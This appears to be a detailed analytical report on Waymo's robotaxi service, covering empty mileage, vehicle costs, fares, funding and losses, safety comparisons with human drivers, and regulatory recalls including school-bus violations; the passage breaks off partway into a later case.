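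The weekly total of over 4 million miles averages about 155 miles a day for each of 3,650 cars. Assuming an average speed of 15 miles an hour in city traffic, a car was moving for a little over ten hours a day. A human driver could drive that long in a day, but not every day of the week. The car spent the rest of the time charging, being cleaned or parked.

The 4 million figure is believable. Waymo counted about 171 million rider-only miles through the end of 2025 and more than 270 million through the end of June 2026, so its cars averaged roughly 3.8 million miles a week over those six months.

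### Nearly half the miles are empty

Waymo's cars in California had a customer aboard for about half the miles they drove in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard reports 33.3 million miles and 4.08 million rides for that quarter, or 8.2 miles per ride, close to the national estimate of roughly 8. The average passenger trip was 4.25 miles, so the other 3.9 miles per ride were empty.

| California | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
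|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | about 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Rides | about 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven per ride | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Average passenger trip, in miles | 3.93 | 4.25 |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |

The second-quarter totals, calculated from the percentage changes Hubbard gives, imply that about 4.4 million of the 5.1 million extra miles were empty. The empty share rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Longer trips should have lowered it, so the underlying increase was larger than those figures show.

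The national match is also slightly misleading. In spring, when Waymo announced half a million weekly paid rides, its California cars were driving less than 7 miles per ride. Cars in the rest of the country must have driven about 10 miles per ride for the national average to be 8. That would fit Phoenix, which is sprawling, and the cities where Waymo was still testing cars with nobody in them.

In Raifman's analysis, the share of California miles driven with a passenger rose from 45% to around 58% as the service matured. It lost about half of that gain in the third quarter.

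Hubbard offers three possible explanations: Waymo had more cars than customers needed, it was positioning cars for an expansion, or it was using them inefficiently while its freeway service resumed after a pause of more than two months.

Demand was weak in July and August, when weekly rides averaged 288,000, down from 315,000 in June. But weak demand alone would have left cars parked or driving less, and Waymo's cars drove 18% more. A larger fleet could account for some of the extra driving, though the national counts suggest the fleet grew only modestly between May and October. The freeway pause is an even weaker explanation, because it took up more of the second quarter than of the third.

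Expansion best fits the rise in the empty share. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in one quarter, faster than empty miles as a whole, so miles driven toward waiting customers must have grown more slowly. In mid-August the CPUC approved a much larger territory, and the area in Waymo's filing went from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 tracts in 18. Waymo also drove in San Diego for weeks before opening to public riders there. If expansion is the main cause, the empty share should fall again as customers in the new areas start to book. The filings don't show where the empty miles were driven, so nobody outside Waymo can check this yet.

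The California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, estimated that human drivers for Uber and Lyft had no passenger for about 39% of their miles in 2018. At that rate, a 4.25-mile trip takes about 6.9 total miles of driving, compared with 8.2 for Waymo.

Those numbers matter for congestion because an empty car takes up as much road as a full one. A Waymo ride that replaces an Uber ride adds a little over a mile of traffic. A ride that replaces a trip in the customer's own car nearly doubles the distance driven, although it may save a search for parking. If the customer would have walked or taken the bus, all 8.2 miles are new. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority attributed about half of the growth in the city's congestion between 2010 and 2016 to Uber and Lyft. Waymo's fleet is still far smaller than theirs was, and 16 million empty miles in a quarter is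 a tiny share of all driving in California. But the cars are concentrated in a few dense neighborhoods, where the effect would show up first.

Waymo has little financial reason to keep empty cars off the road. It has no drivers to pay, and the electricity for 3.9 empty miles probably costs around 40 cents. But empty driving wears out the cars, and requests for remote staff to help rise with miles driven rather than with the number of rides.

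### The cars and what they cost

Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) describes the plant in Mesa, Arizona, where the company converts its Jaguar I-Paces with Magna, which makes cars and car parts for other brands. Jaguar no longer makes the I-Pace. CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026* reported in May 2025 that Waymo was receiving its final shipment of I-Paces and planned to add 2,000 robotaxis to its existing 1,500, for a total of 3,500. In May 2026 it had 3,871 fifth-generation cars, nearly 400 more than that total, so Waymo probably has few Jaguars left to convert, and further growth depends on other vehicles.

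The main one so far is the Ojai, a boxy electric van with sliding doors and a low step. Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds the base vehicle in Ningbo, and Waymo installs its own equipment in Mesa. The Ojai takes four passengers, because nobody may sit in the driver's seat. The public began riding in it in mid-2026. Its Chinese origin is a financial risk because the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to more than 100% in 2024, which could double the price of the base van. How much Waymo pays is not public.

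The planned Hyundai Ioniq 5 would avoid that tariff. Fortune (2024) reported that Hyundai would build the cars at its new plant in Georgia with the self-driving technology already installed. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Hyundai now expects to make "tens of thousands" of them for Waymo.

Sacra estimates that a fully equipped Waymo car costs $80,000 or more, but Waymo has not published a figure. The sixth-generation system should lower the cost, mainly by using fewer parts. It has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five, and still has six radars. Waymo also designed the system to fit different vehicles, so that it can spread the engineering cost over more cars and switch to cheaper ones. The size of the saving can only be guessed until Waymo or a supplier publishes prices.

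Each car gives so many rides that its price adds only a few dollars to the cost of each one. A car that gives 137 rides a week for five years gives about 35,600 rides, so an $80,000 car costs about $2.25 a ride. Five years is an assumption, and a heavily used taxi might not last that long. A car that cost twice as much would come to about $4.50 a ride. Halving the number of rides per day would also double the hardware cost of each ride, which is why idle cars in new cities are expensive.

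### What riders pay

Obi, an app that compares ride-hail prices, has published the most useful fare comparison. It looked at San Francisco prices in spring 2025 and again from late November 2025 to January 1, 2026, when it sampled about 94,000 rides.

| Average price in San Francisco | Spring 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |

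Waymo rides cost 31% more than Uber rides in the spring but 13% more by winter. Waymo's premium over Lyft fell from 41% to 27%. These gaps narrowed mostly because Uber and Lyft raised their prices.

These prices exclude tips, and without them Waymo is the most expensive of the three. A 15% tip would raise the average Uber fare to about $20.09, slightly more than Waymo's, and the average Lyft fare to $17.79.

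People pay extra for a Waymo, which suggests that many of them like riding without a driver. The higher price might also reflect a shortage of cars. When a company can't serve everyone who wants a ride, cutting the price mostly makes the wait longer. If so, Waymo's fares should fall as its fleet grows. The study covers only one city, one of Waymo's busiest, and predates the ten-city service of March 2026, so it is weak evidence of what a ride costs in Houston or Orlando.

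*Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes a plan that gives invited customers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix priority when cars are scarce and returns 10% of each fare as credit. A subscriber has to spend about $300 a month, the price of around 15 rides in San Francisco, for the credit to cover the $29.99 fee.

### Funding

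Waymo pays for its growth mostly with its owners' money. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). That valuation includes the new cash ("post-money"), so the investors valued the existing business at $110 billion. Waymo said the outside firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia led the round.

Most of the $16 billion came from Alphabet, however. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) puts the parent company's contribution at $13 billion, which leaves about $3 billion from everyone else. Outside investors bought less than 3% of the company at the $126 billion valuation. Waymo's previous round, in October 2024, raised $5.6 billion at a valuation above $45 billion.

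In October 2026 Waymo borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, reports that the investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the loan and that Waymo originally sought a little over $3 billion. Lenders were evidently keen, but they charged for the risk. Bloomberg's sources put the interest rate 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, and that margin alone comes to about $260 million a year.

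DiMauro reports that Waymo plans to use the loan to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. At Sacra's figure of $80,000 per car, 16,000 more cars would cost about $1.3 billion, a quarter of the loan. Either the cars cost far more than that, or much of the money will go to depots, chargers, staff and running losses.

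### Revenue and losses

Waymo does not make money. Octus' *Waymo seeking up to $3B from private lenders to fuel growth* describes it as "EBITDA-negative", which means it loses money even before counting interest, taxes and the declining value of its cars and equipment. One of Octus' sources expected the loan Waymo is seeking to be among the largest ever for an EBITDA-negative company.

How much Waymo loses is harder to say, because Alphabet reports its results only as part of Other Bets, a division that combines several businesses. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, gives the division's third-quarter revenue as $372 million and its operating loss as $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Alphabet says the division's revenue comes mainly from autonomous transportation and internet services, but it does not publish the split.

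The division's revenue is a poor guide to Waymo's sales. It grew by 8% in a year, while rides in California grew by 53%. Revenue may have grown more slowly because Waymo was a fairly small part of the total, other businesses in the division shrank, Waymo earned less per ride, or all three.

Sacra estimates Waymo's own revenue at $355 million a year as of February 2026. Waymo was then providing 400,000 to 450,000 rides a week, so this comes to $15 to $17 a ride, somewhat below the San Francisco fares. Cheaper cities, discounts and Uber's share of the fares in Austin and Atlanta could explain the difference. At the same revenue per ride, 500,000 rides a week would bring in roughly $100 million to $110 million a quarter, a bit under a third of the division's revenue. On Sacra's figure, investors valued Waymo at about 355 times its annual revenue, and the margin on the new loan would equal nearly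 three-quarters of that revenue.

The division's loss is also an imperfect measure of Waymo's finances, since some of it belongs to other businesses and some may have nothing to do with operating cars. For example, Sacra notes that Alphabet recorded a $2.1 billion employee compensation charge because Waymo's valuation had risen. Still, Waymo very likely accounts for much of the loss. Even half of it would come to over $150 per ride, based on roughly 6.5 million rides a quarter at 500,000 a week.

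Most of a gap that size must come from spending that does not depend on how many people ride this week, such as engineers' salaries, computing, and preparing cities that have no customers yet. Fares that are a few dollars too low or cars that are too expensive can't explain it. A ride in San Francisco could therefore already bring in more than it costs to provide, once the car and software are in place, but Waymo has not published the figures that would show whether it does. Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the same quarter, so it can afford to wait for Waymo to become profitable.

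## Is Waymo safer than human drivers after 200 million miles?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar city streets. Waymo estimates about 80% fewer, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, came to almost the same figure. Nobody can yet tell whether the cars also kill fewer people, because deaths are too rare to measure over a few hundred million miles. Waymo passed 200 million rider-only miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026).

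### How the comparison works

Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires crash counts and miles driven for both. Waymo's crash data come from reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Waymo publishes its rider-only miles voluntarily. For humans, researchers use state databases of police crash reports and official estimates of how far people drive in each area.

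Waymo's reported crash rate is higher than the national rate from police reports, but the two aren't directly comparable because Waymo has to report tiny bumps that most drivers would never mention to the police. Jang counts 648 reported Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million miles. Nationally, police reports for 2022 covered about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph.

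A fair comparison also has to use the rate at which individual vehicles crash, which means counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a human driver and a Waymo adds only one crashed Waymo. Counting crashes would lower the national figure from 3.3 to 1.9 and understate how often an individual human driver crashes by about 40%.

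To avoid the problem of tiny bumps, Waymo concentrates on three outcomes:

- **Any injury:** someone in the crash reports an injury, however minor.
- **Airbag deployment:** an airbag goes off in any vehicle in the crash. Waymo also publishes a narrower version that covers only airbags in its own car.
- **Serious injury or worse:** a police report records that someone died or had an incapacitating injury.

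These categories overlap, and each crash counts once however many people it hurts. They include injuries to people outside the Waymo, and crashes count regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo limits the human benchmark to passenger vehicles in the counties it serves and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of a city where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. For the any-injury outcome, it also adjusts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, which means 100 crashes occur for every 68 reported, so the correction raises the benchmark by 47%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

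The underreporting correction matters less than one might think. Without it, Waymo's latest reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

### Waymo's published record

In March 2026, Waymo released data through December 2025, shortly before the 200-million-mile mark. In June it released data covering 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026), and in September it published data through June 2026. Rates in the table are per million miles.

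| Outcome | Miles | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected of humans | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 170.7 million | 0.71 | 3.90 | 122 | 666 | 82% (78–85%) |
| Any injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag, any vehicle | 170.7 million | 0.28 | 1.63 | 48 | 278 | 83% (77–87%) |
| Airbag, any vehicle | 271.3 million | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
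| Serious injury or worse | 170.7 million | 0.02 | 0.22 | 3 | 38 | 92% (77–98%) |
| Serious injury or worse | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The rates and reductions come from Waymo, and the crash counts are derived from them. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They account for chance variation in Waymo's small crash counts but treat the benchmark as exact. Chance has little effect on the benchmark because it covers billions of miles, but the intervals don't account for any errors in how Waymo built it.

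The number of serious crashes stayed at three while the mileage grew by 100 million. The benchmark predicts about 20 serious crashes over that distance. Waymo's earlier rate predicts about two, so having none was a little lucky but not surprising. The count could still rise, because Waymo checks each possible serious injury against the police report and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report by publication.

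The results by city raise a bigger question about the benchmark.

| Area, through June 2026 | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury-crash rate | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

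Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar across cities, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Perhaps crowded streets raise the crash rate of human drivers much more than Waymo's. But police in different cities may also record injuries differently, and the adjustment for dense districts may be too large. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles and more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so the national result depends heavily on that city. If San Francisco's benchmark were as low as Los Angeles's, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 73%.

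In September, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That is too strong, because the 841 is the difference between Waymo's crashes and an estimate of human drivers' crashes that includes unreported ones. The comparison also treats every Waymo mile as one a human would otherwise have driven, though some riders would have walked or taken the bus, and some miles were driven empty.

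Waymo's March estimate that its cars were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days holds up better. At 4 million miles a week, a difference of 0.2 serious crashes per million miles comes to 0.8 prevented a week, or roughly one every nine days. This calculation also assumes that the miles replaced human driving.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

The methods behind these figures come from a series of journal papers by Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo. Their 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The 2025 paper extended this to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types to see whether the improvement was general or came from only one or two of them. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

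Waymo has since updated the same breakdown. These are the injury crashes through June 2026:

| Crash type | Expected of humans | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
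| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear. This could be because its cars rarely make mistakes but can't do much about the driver behind them, or because they brake too suddenly and get hit. Waymo's table can't be used to separate these explanations because it doesn't show which car was in front.

*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also rear-ended 40% less often. If sudden braking were a serious problem, they should have been rear-ended more often than human-driven cars.

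### The IIHS study

IIHS is the best outside check on Waymo's figures because its researchers sorted the crashes themselves. They collected federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 for Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies, and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. That left 736 crashes with the automation engaged. They read the description of each and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

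Of those crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than theirs. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports reductions of 81% for injury crashes and 85% for crashes involving only one vehicle. With 64 Waymo crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone gives the 68% reduction a range of roughly 59% to 75%.

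The results varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven too few miles there for a reliable comparison. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent police reporting. If the city's police record fewer minor crashes, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

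The "reasonable person" test is the obvious weakness because it rests on the researchers' judgment. Jang, whose second paper on crash types appears below, notes that police had some involvement in 16% of the crashes that IIHS judged unreportable. That is about 90 crashes across all the companies, compared with the 159 that IIHS counted. If the same proportion applied to driverless Waymos and all of those crashes belonged in the total, the reduction would shrink from 68% to about 50%. However, IIHS says that around half of all crashes go unreported. This makes the test harder on Waymo, because the human total includes only crashes that someone reported, while Waymo's includes every crash that someone should have reported.

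IIHS still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. The other companies publish no comparable figures, so the same calculation is impossible for Tesla or Zoox. The researchers also concluded that reading every report by hand will not work as fleets grow, and called for a better federal reporting system.

### Comparing the mix of crashes

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided the mileage problem by comparing the kinds of crashes automated cars and human drivers have, not how often they crash. A language model sorted 2,450 federal crash reports, from every company that files them, into the categories NHTSA uses for human crashes. Because the human data ended in 2024, 828 of these crashes could be compared with human ones. Most of the driverless crashes among the 828 involved Waymos.

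Two kinds of crash made up a clearly smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For turns across another vehicle's path, such as a left turn through oncoming traffic, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share. For crashes involving no other road user, it was 19% to 56%. The ranges reflect different rules about which minor crashes to exclude.

In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it. For human drivers overall, the two numbers are equal because every rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. The IIHS rates imply a ratio of about 15 to 100, so two quite different methods give similar results.

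The mix of crash types doesn't show how often the cars crash, so a company with a good mix could still have a high crash rate. The model also sorted the crashes imperfectly, and its crash type matched the structured data only 74% of the time. Correcting for those errors strengthened the single-vehicle result, but the left-turn result is harder to check.

### Insurance claims and fault

These crash rates don't account for who was at fault. Insurance claims are a better guide to fault, because people usually claim against the driver they hold responsible. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo on two studies of such claims.

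The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles. Jang's pricing paper gives its totals as nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, which were 88% and 92% below the human rates. Two injury claims is a very small count, but human drivers would have had about 25 over the same distance. The second study also compared Waymo with people driving recent cars, which have better safety equipment, and the reductions were nearly the same, at 86% and 90%. Both studies are now old and together cover only a small part of the miles Waymo has now driven.

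Journalists have also reviewed serious crashes individually. Understanding AI examined 45 when Waymo had driven 96 million miles. The one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in Austin, where a front wheel came off a car and the passenger had a minor injury. An earlier tally, which SegmentFault summarizes, covered 38 crashes between July 2024 and February 2025. It counted one as clearly Waymo's fault and 34 as mostly or entirely the fault of other people.

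These reviews rely heavily on descriptions that Waymo wrote, so they probably make it look somewhat safer than it is. In Jang's study of crash types, for example, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had done the hitting in 26 crashes. The language model, working from the companies' descriptions, classified only seven of those crashes that way.

### Why deaths remain an open question

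Between 1.1 and 1.4 people have died per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At those rates, one would expect 2.2 to 2.8 deaths over 200 million miles.

With so few expected deaths, luck can easily decide the outcome. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average would have about a 9% chance (e^−2.4) of driving 200 million miles without a death. Researchers usually want that chance below 5% before they call a difference real, which would take about 250 million miles with no deaths.

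Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. There have been at least three fatal crashes with a driverless Waymo:

- **San Francisco, January 19, 2025.** A car hit a Waymo from behind at high speed while the Waymo was waiting at a red light. SegmentFault reports that the six-car pileup killed one person and a dog and injured five other people.
- **Tempe, Arizona, September 14, 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo. A second vehicle then struck the rider and drove off, Boing Boing (2025) reported. Waymo's federal crash report, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes its car as slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian.
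- **Dallas, August 7, 2026.** A car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

In each case, another driver or rider appears to have started the crash. But the details of the Tempe crash come mainly from Waymo, and a police account of who started a crash doesn't show whether a different driver could have avoided it.

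The first two crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. At the national rate, 3.3 deaths would be expected over that distance, and a fleet with that rate would have two or fewer about 37% of the time. The record is therefore consistent with Waymo's cars being as deadly as average or much safer.

The national rate is also a crude benchmark. It includes fast rural roads, which are deadlier per mile than city streets, so it probably overstates how many deaths to expect from Waymo. But it counts each death once, even though a typical fatal crash involves more than one vehicle. The list above includes every death in a crash involving a Waymo, so a comparable human rate would count each death once for every vehicle involved, which would make it higher. These two errors partly offset each other, and nobody knows which is larger.

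The safer Waymo's cars are, the fewer miles they need to drive to show that their death rate is lower than human drivers'. If their true death rate were 80% below the national rate, about 460 million miles should be enough, which Waymo would reach around the middle of 2027 at 4 million miles a week. If the rate were only 50% below, it would take about 1.3 billion miles.

Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths. It points to a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the test itself, and a simulation can't include failures that its designers didn't think of.

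The low rate of serious injuries is better evidence. Many fatal crashes begin like serious-injury crashes and end slightly worse, so it would be strange for serious-injury crashes to fall by 95% while fatal crashes stayed the same. It is still possible, because a rare software failure at high speed could kill several people without first causing a series of lesser injuries.

### Who should Waymo be compared with?

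Waymo's benchmark is the average of everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's headline about the IIHS study called the human safety bar "way too low". A sober, attentive driver in a new car is a much higher standard, and closer to what passengers hope for when they order a taxi.

Waymo responds that comparing its cars with the average driver shows the effect of adding them to the roads as they are now. It also says that sober drivers' crash rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both points are fair. The average driver is the right comparison for judging whether a city has fewer injuries with Waymo. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend's car needs a different comparison, which these studies don't provide. The Swiss Re comparison with newer cars helps a little, but it adjusts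 only for the car.

Professional drivers would make another useful benchmark. Waymo says there is no public data on ride-hail drivers that covers a wide range of outcomes. But Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made a basic comparison in San Francisco, using crash and mileage figures that Uber reported to the CPUC. Self-driving cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers did. The driverless part of the study covered only about a million Waymo miles, far too few to judge serious crashes. Nobody has repeated the comparison at close to the current scale.

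A separate concern is that Waymo supplies the mileage, reports the crashes and wrote most of the papers. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider its data incomplete. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report these crashes, that independent reviewers checked its methods before journals published them, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS result makes it very unlikely that Waymo invented the improvement, but it is weaker evidence for the exact size, which depends on many benchmark choices that a company might make in its own favor without being dishonest. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a per-mile comparison is fair only if the benchmark also matches the places and conditions in which the cars drive.

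### Empty cars and freeways

An empty Waymo has no occupants to injure, while a human-driven car always has a driver. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes he compared, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, against 66% of the human ones. The driverless share rose to 44% when he counted only cars with someone aboard, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

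Waymo reasonably answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in its car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. If every Waymo crash, including those with empty cars, had been as likely to cause an injury as the ones with people aboard, Waymo's injury rate would be about 56% higher, and the reduction would be 72% instead of 82%. Also removing the underreporting correction would lower the reduction to about 59%. These estimates are rough because Jang had only 80 crashes with people aboard, some involving other companies, but even a 59% reduction is a large improvement.

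Empty miles also nearly double the distance driven when someone takes a Waymo instead of their own car. At the latest national crash rates, the switch still reduces injury crashes per trip by about 66%. The extra driving would cancel that benefit only if Waymo drove more than five miles for each human mile it replaced.

Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets, and the company says it has driven too little on freeways for a useful comparison. A crash at 65 mph involves nearly five times the energy of one at 30 mph, so a good record in city traffic doesn't show that its cars are as safe on freeways. Quartz (2026) notes a related limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

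### Harms that crash counts miss

Waymo's figures leave out any crash in which nothing touches its car. If a Waymo stops in an awkward place and two other drivers collide while swerving around it, the crash is not counted. The police data behind the human benchmark has the same gap, but the gap may favor driverless cars if awkward stops are one of their typical faults. The figures also exclude incidents in which a Waymo blocks an ambulance or illegally passes a school bus, unless there is a collision.

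Injuries to animals aren't counted either. In October 2025 a Waymo killed Kitkat, a well-known neighborhood cat in San Francisco, and about a week later another struck a small dog, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Human drivers kill many cats and dogs too, but there is no reliable count of those deaths to compare with Waymo's record.

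Some critics look at citywide totals instead. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, while deaths rose from 26 to 27. It gives the increase in injuries as 2.6%, but those totals show an increase of 0.4%.

Citywide injury totals are a weak test of Waymo's safety. Waymo's figures imply about 360 fewer injury crashes across the Bay Area through the end of 2025, spread over several years and including crashes that police would never have recorded. Even if every Waymo mile had replaced a human one, San Francisco's yearly injuries would have fallen by several percent at most, and changes in traffic, policing or street design could hide a drop of that size. But the flat totals are a fair objection to the claim that robotaxis have already made the city's streets noticeably safer.

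## Which driving failures led regulators to act?

Regulators acted against Waymo mostly over driving that hurt nobody, so little of it appears in the crash figures. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, drove into closed freeway lanes and moved off while police were directing traffic by hand. The main exception is a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school.

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued five recalls, each covering all or nearly all of its driverless cars.

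| Announced | Vehicles | What the cars could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stop or slow for a school bus, then drive past it too early | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow but not stop for floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a permanent fix to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drive at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update |
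| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Fail to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand | Software update |

The first three counts come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for both November recalls, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871. The lower number matches the count for the June recall, so it was probably carried over from it. If 4,488 is right, Waymo had more cars than the 4,000 that the press reported in the fall.

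Waymo finished updating the software in 3,067 robotaxis three weeks before it filed the paperwork for the first recall, though Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) describes that recall as removing the cars from the road.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. Other drivers must stop until the signals are off. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta reached the right side of such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away down its left side. It passed near children who were getting off, and it passed both the stop arm and the crossing arm, a bar on the front bumper that keeps children from walking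 too close to the bus.

News coverage of the incident prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry on October 17. The agency knew of only one case, but it thought earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

By then Waymo's engineers were investigating a rise in such cases, and in October they found a cause, according to the company's recall filing with NHTSA. The software had long included a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way, although the law required it to stay stopped.

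Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the last on November 14, and of no collisions.

Austin's school district had a longer list of incidents. In a letter summarized by The Robot Report, it said Waymos had illegally passed its school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Waymo was installing the fix over twelve days, so some of those five cars may not have had it yet. But a twentieth incident happened on December 1, two weeks after every car had received the fix.

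The district also asked Waymo to stop driverless operations during school pickup and drop-off times. Waymo refused, according to the district's account in Techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. On November 24, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had suspended operations at those times or planned to. NHTSA sent formal questions on December 3 in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

Waymo publicly promised a voluntary recall and cited its safety record, with twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. That figure is consistent with its later data, but it doesn't address the district's complaint that the cars were passing buses. Waymo's refusal to pause looks worse in hindsight, because the district wanted a pause of only a few hours on school days and the cars kept passing buses for months.

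### Violations after the recall

A case on January 12, 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report released on March 3, reconstructs it from video.

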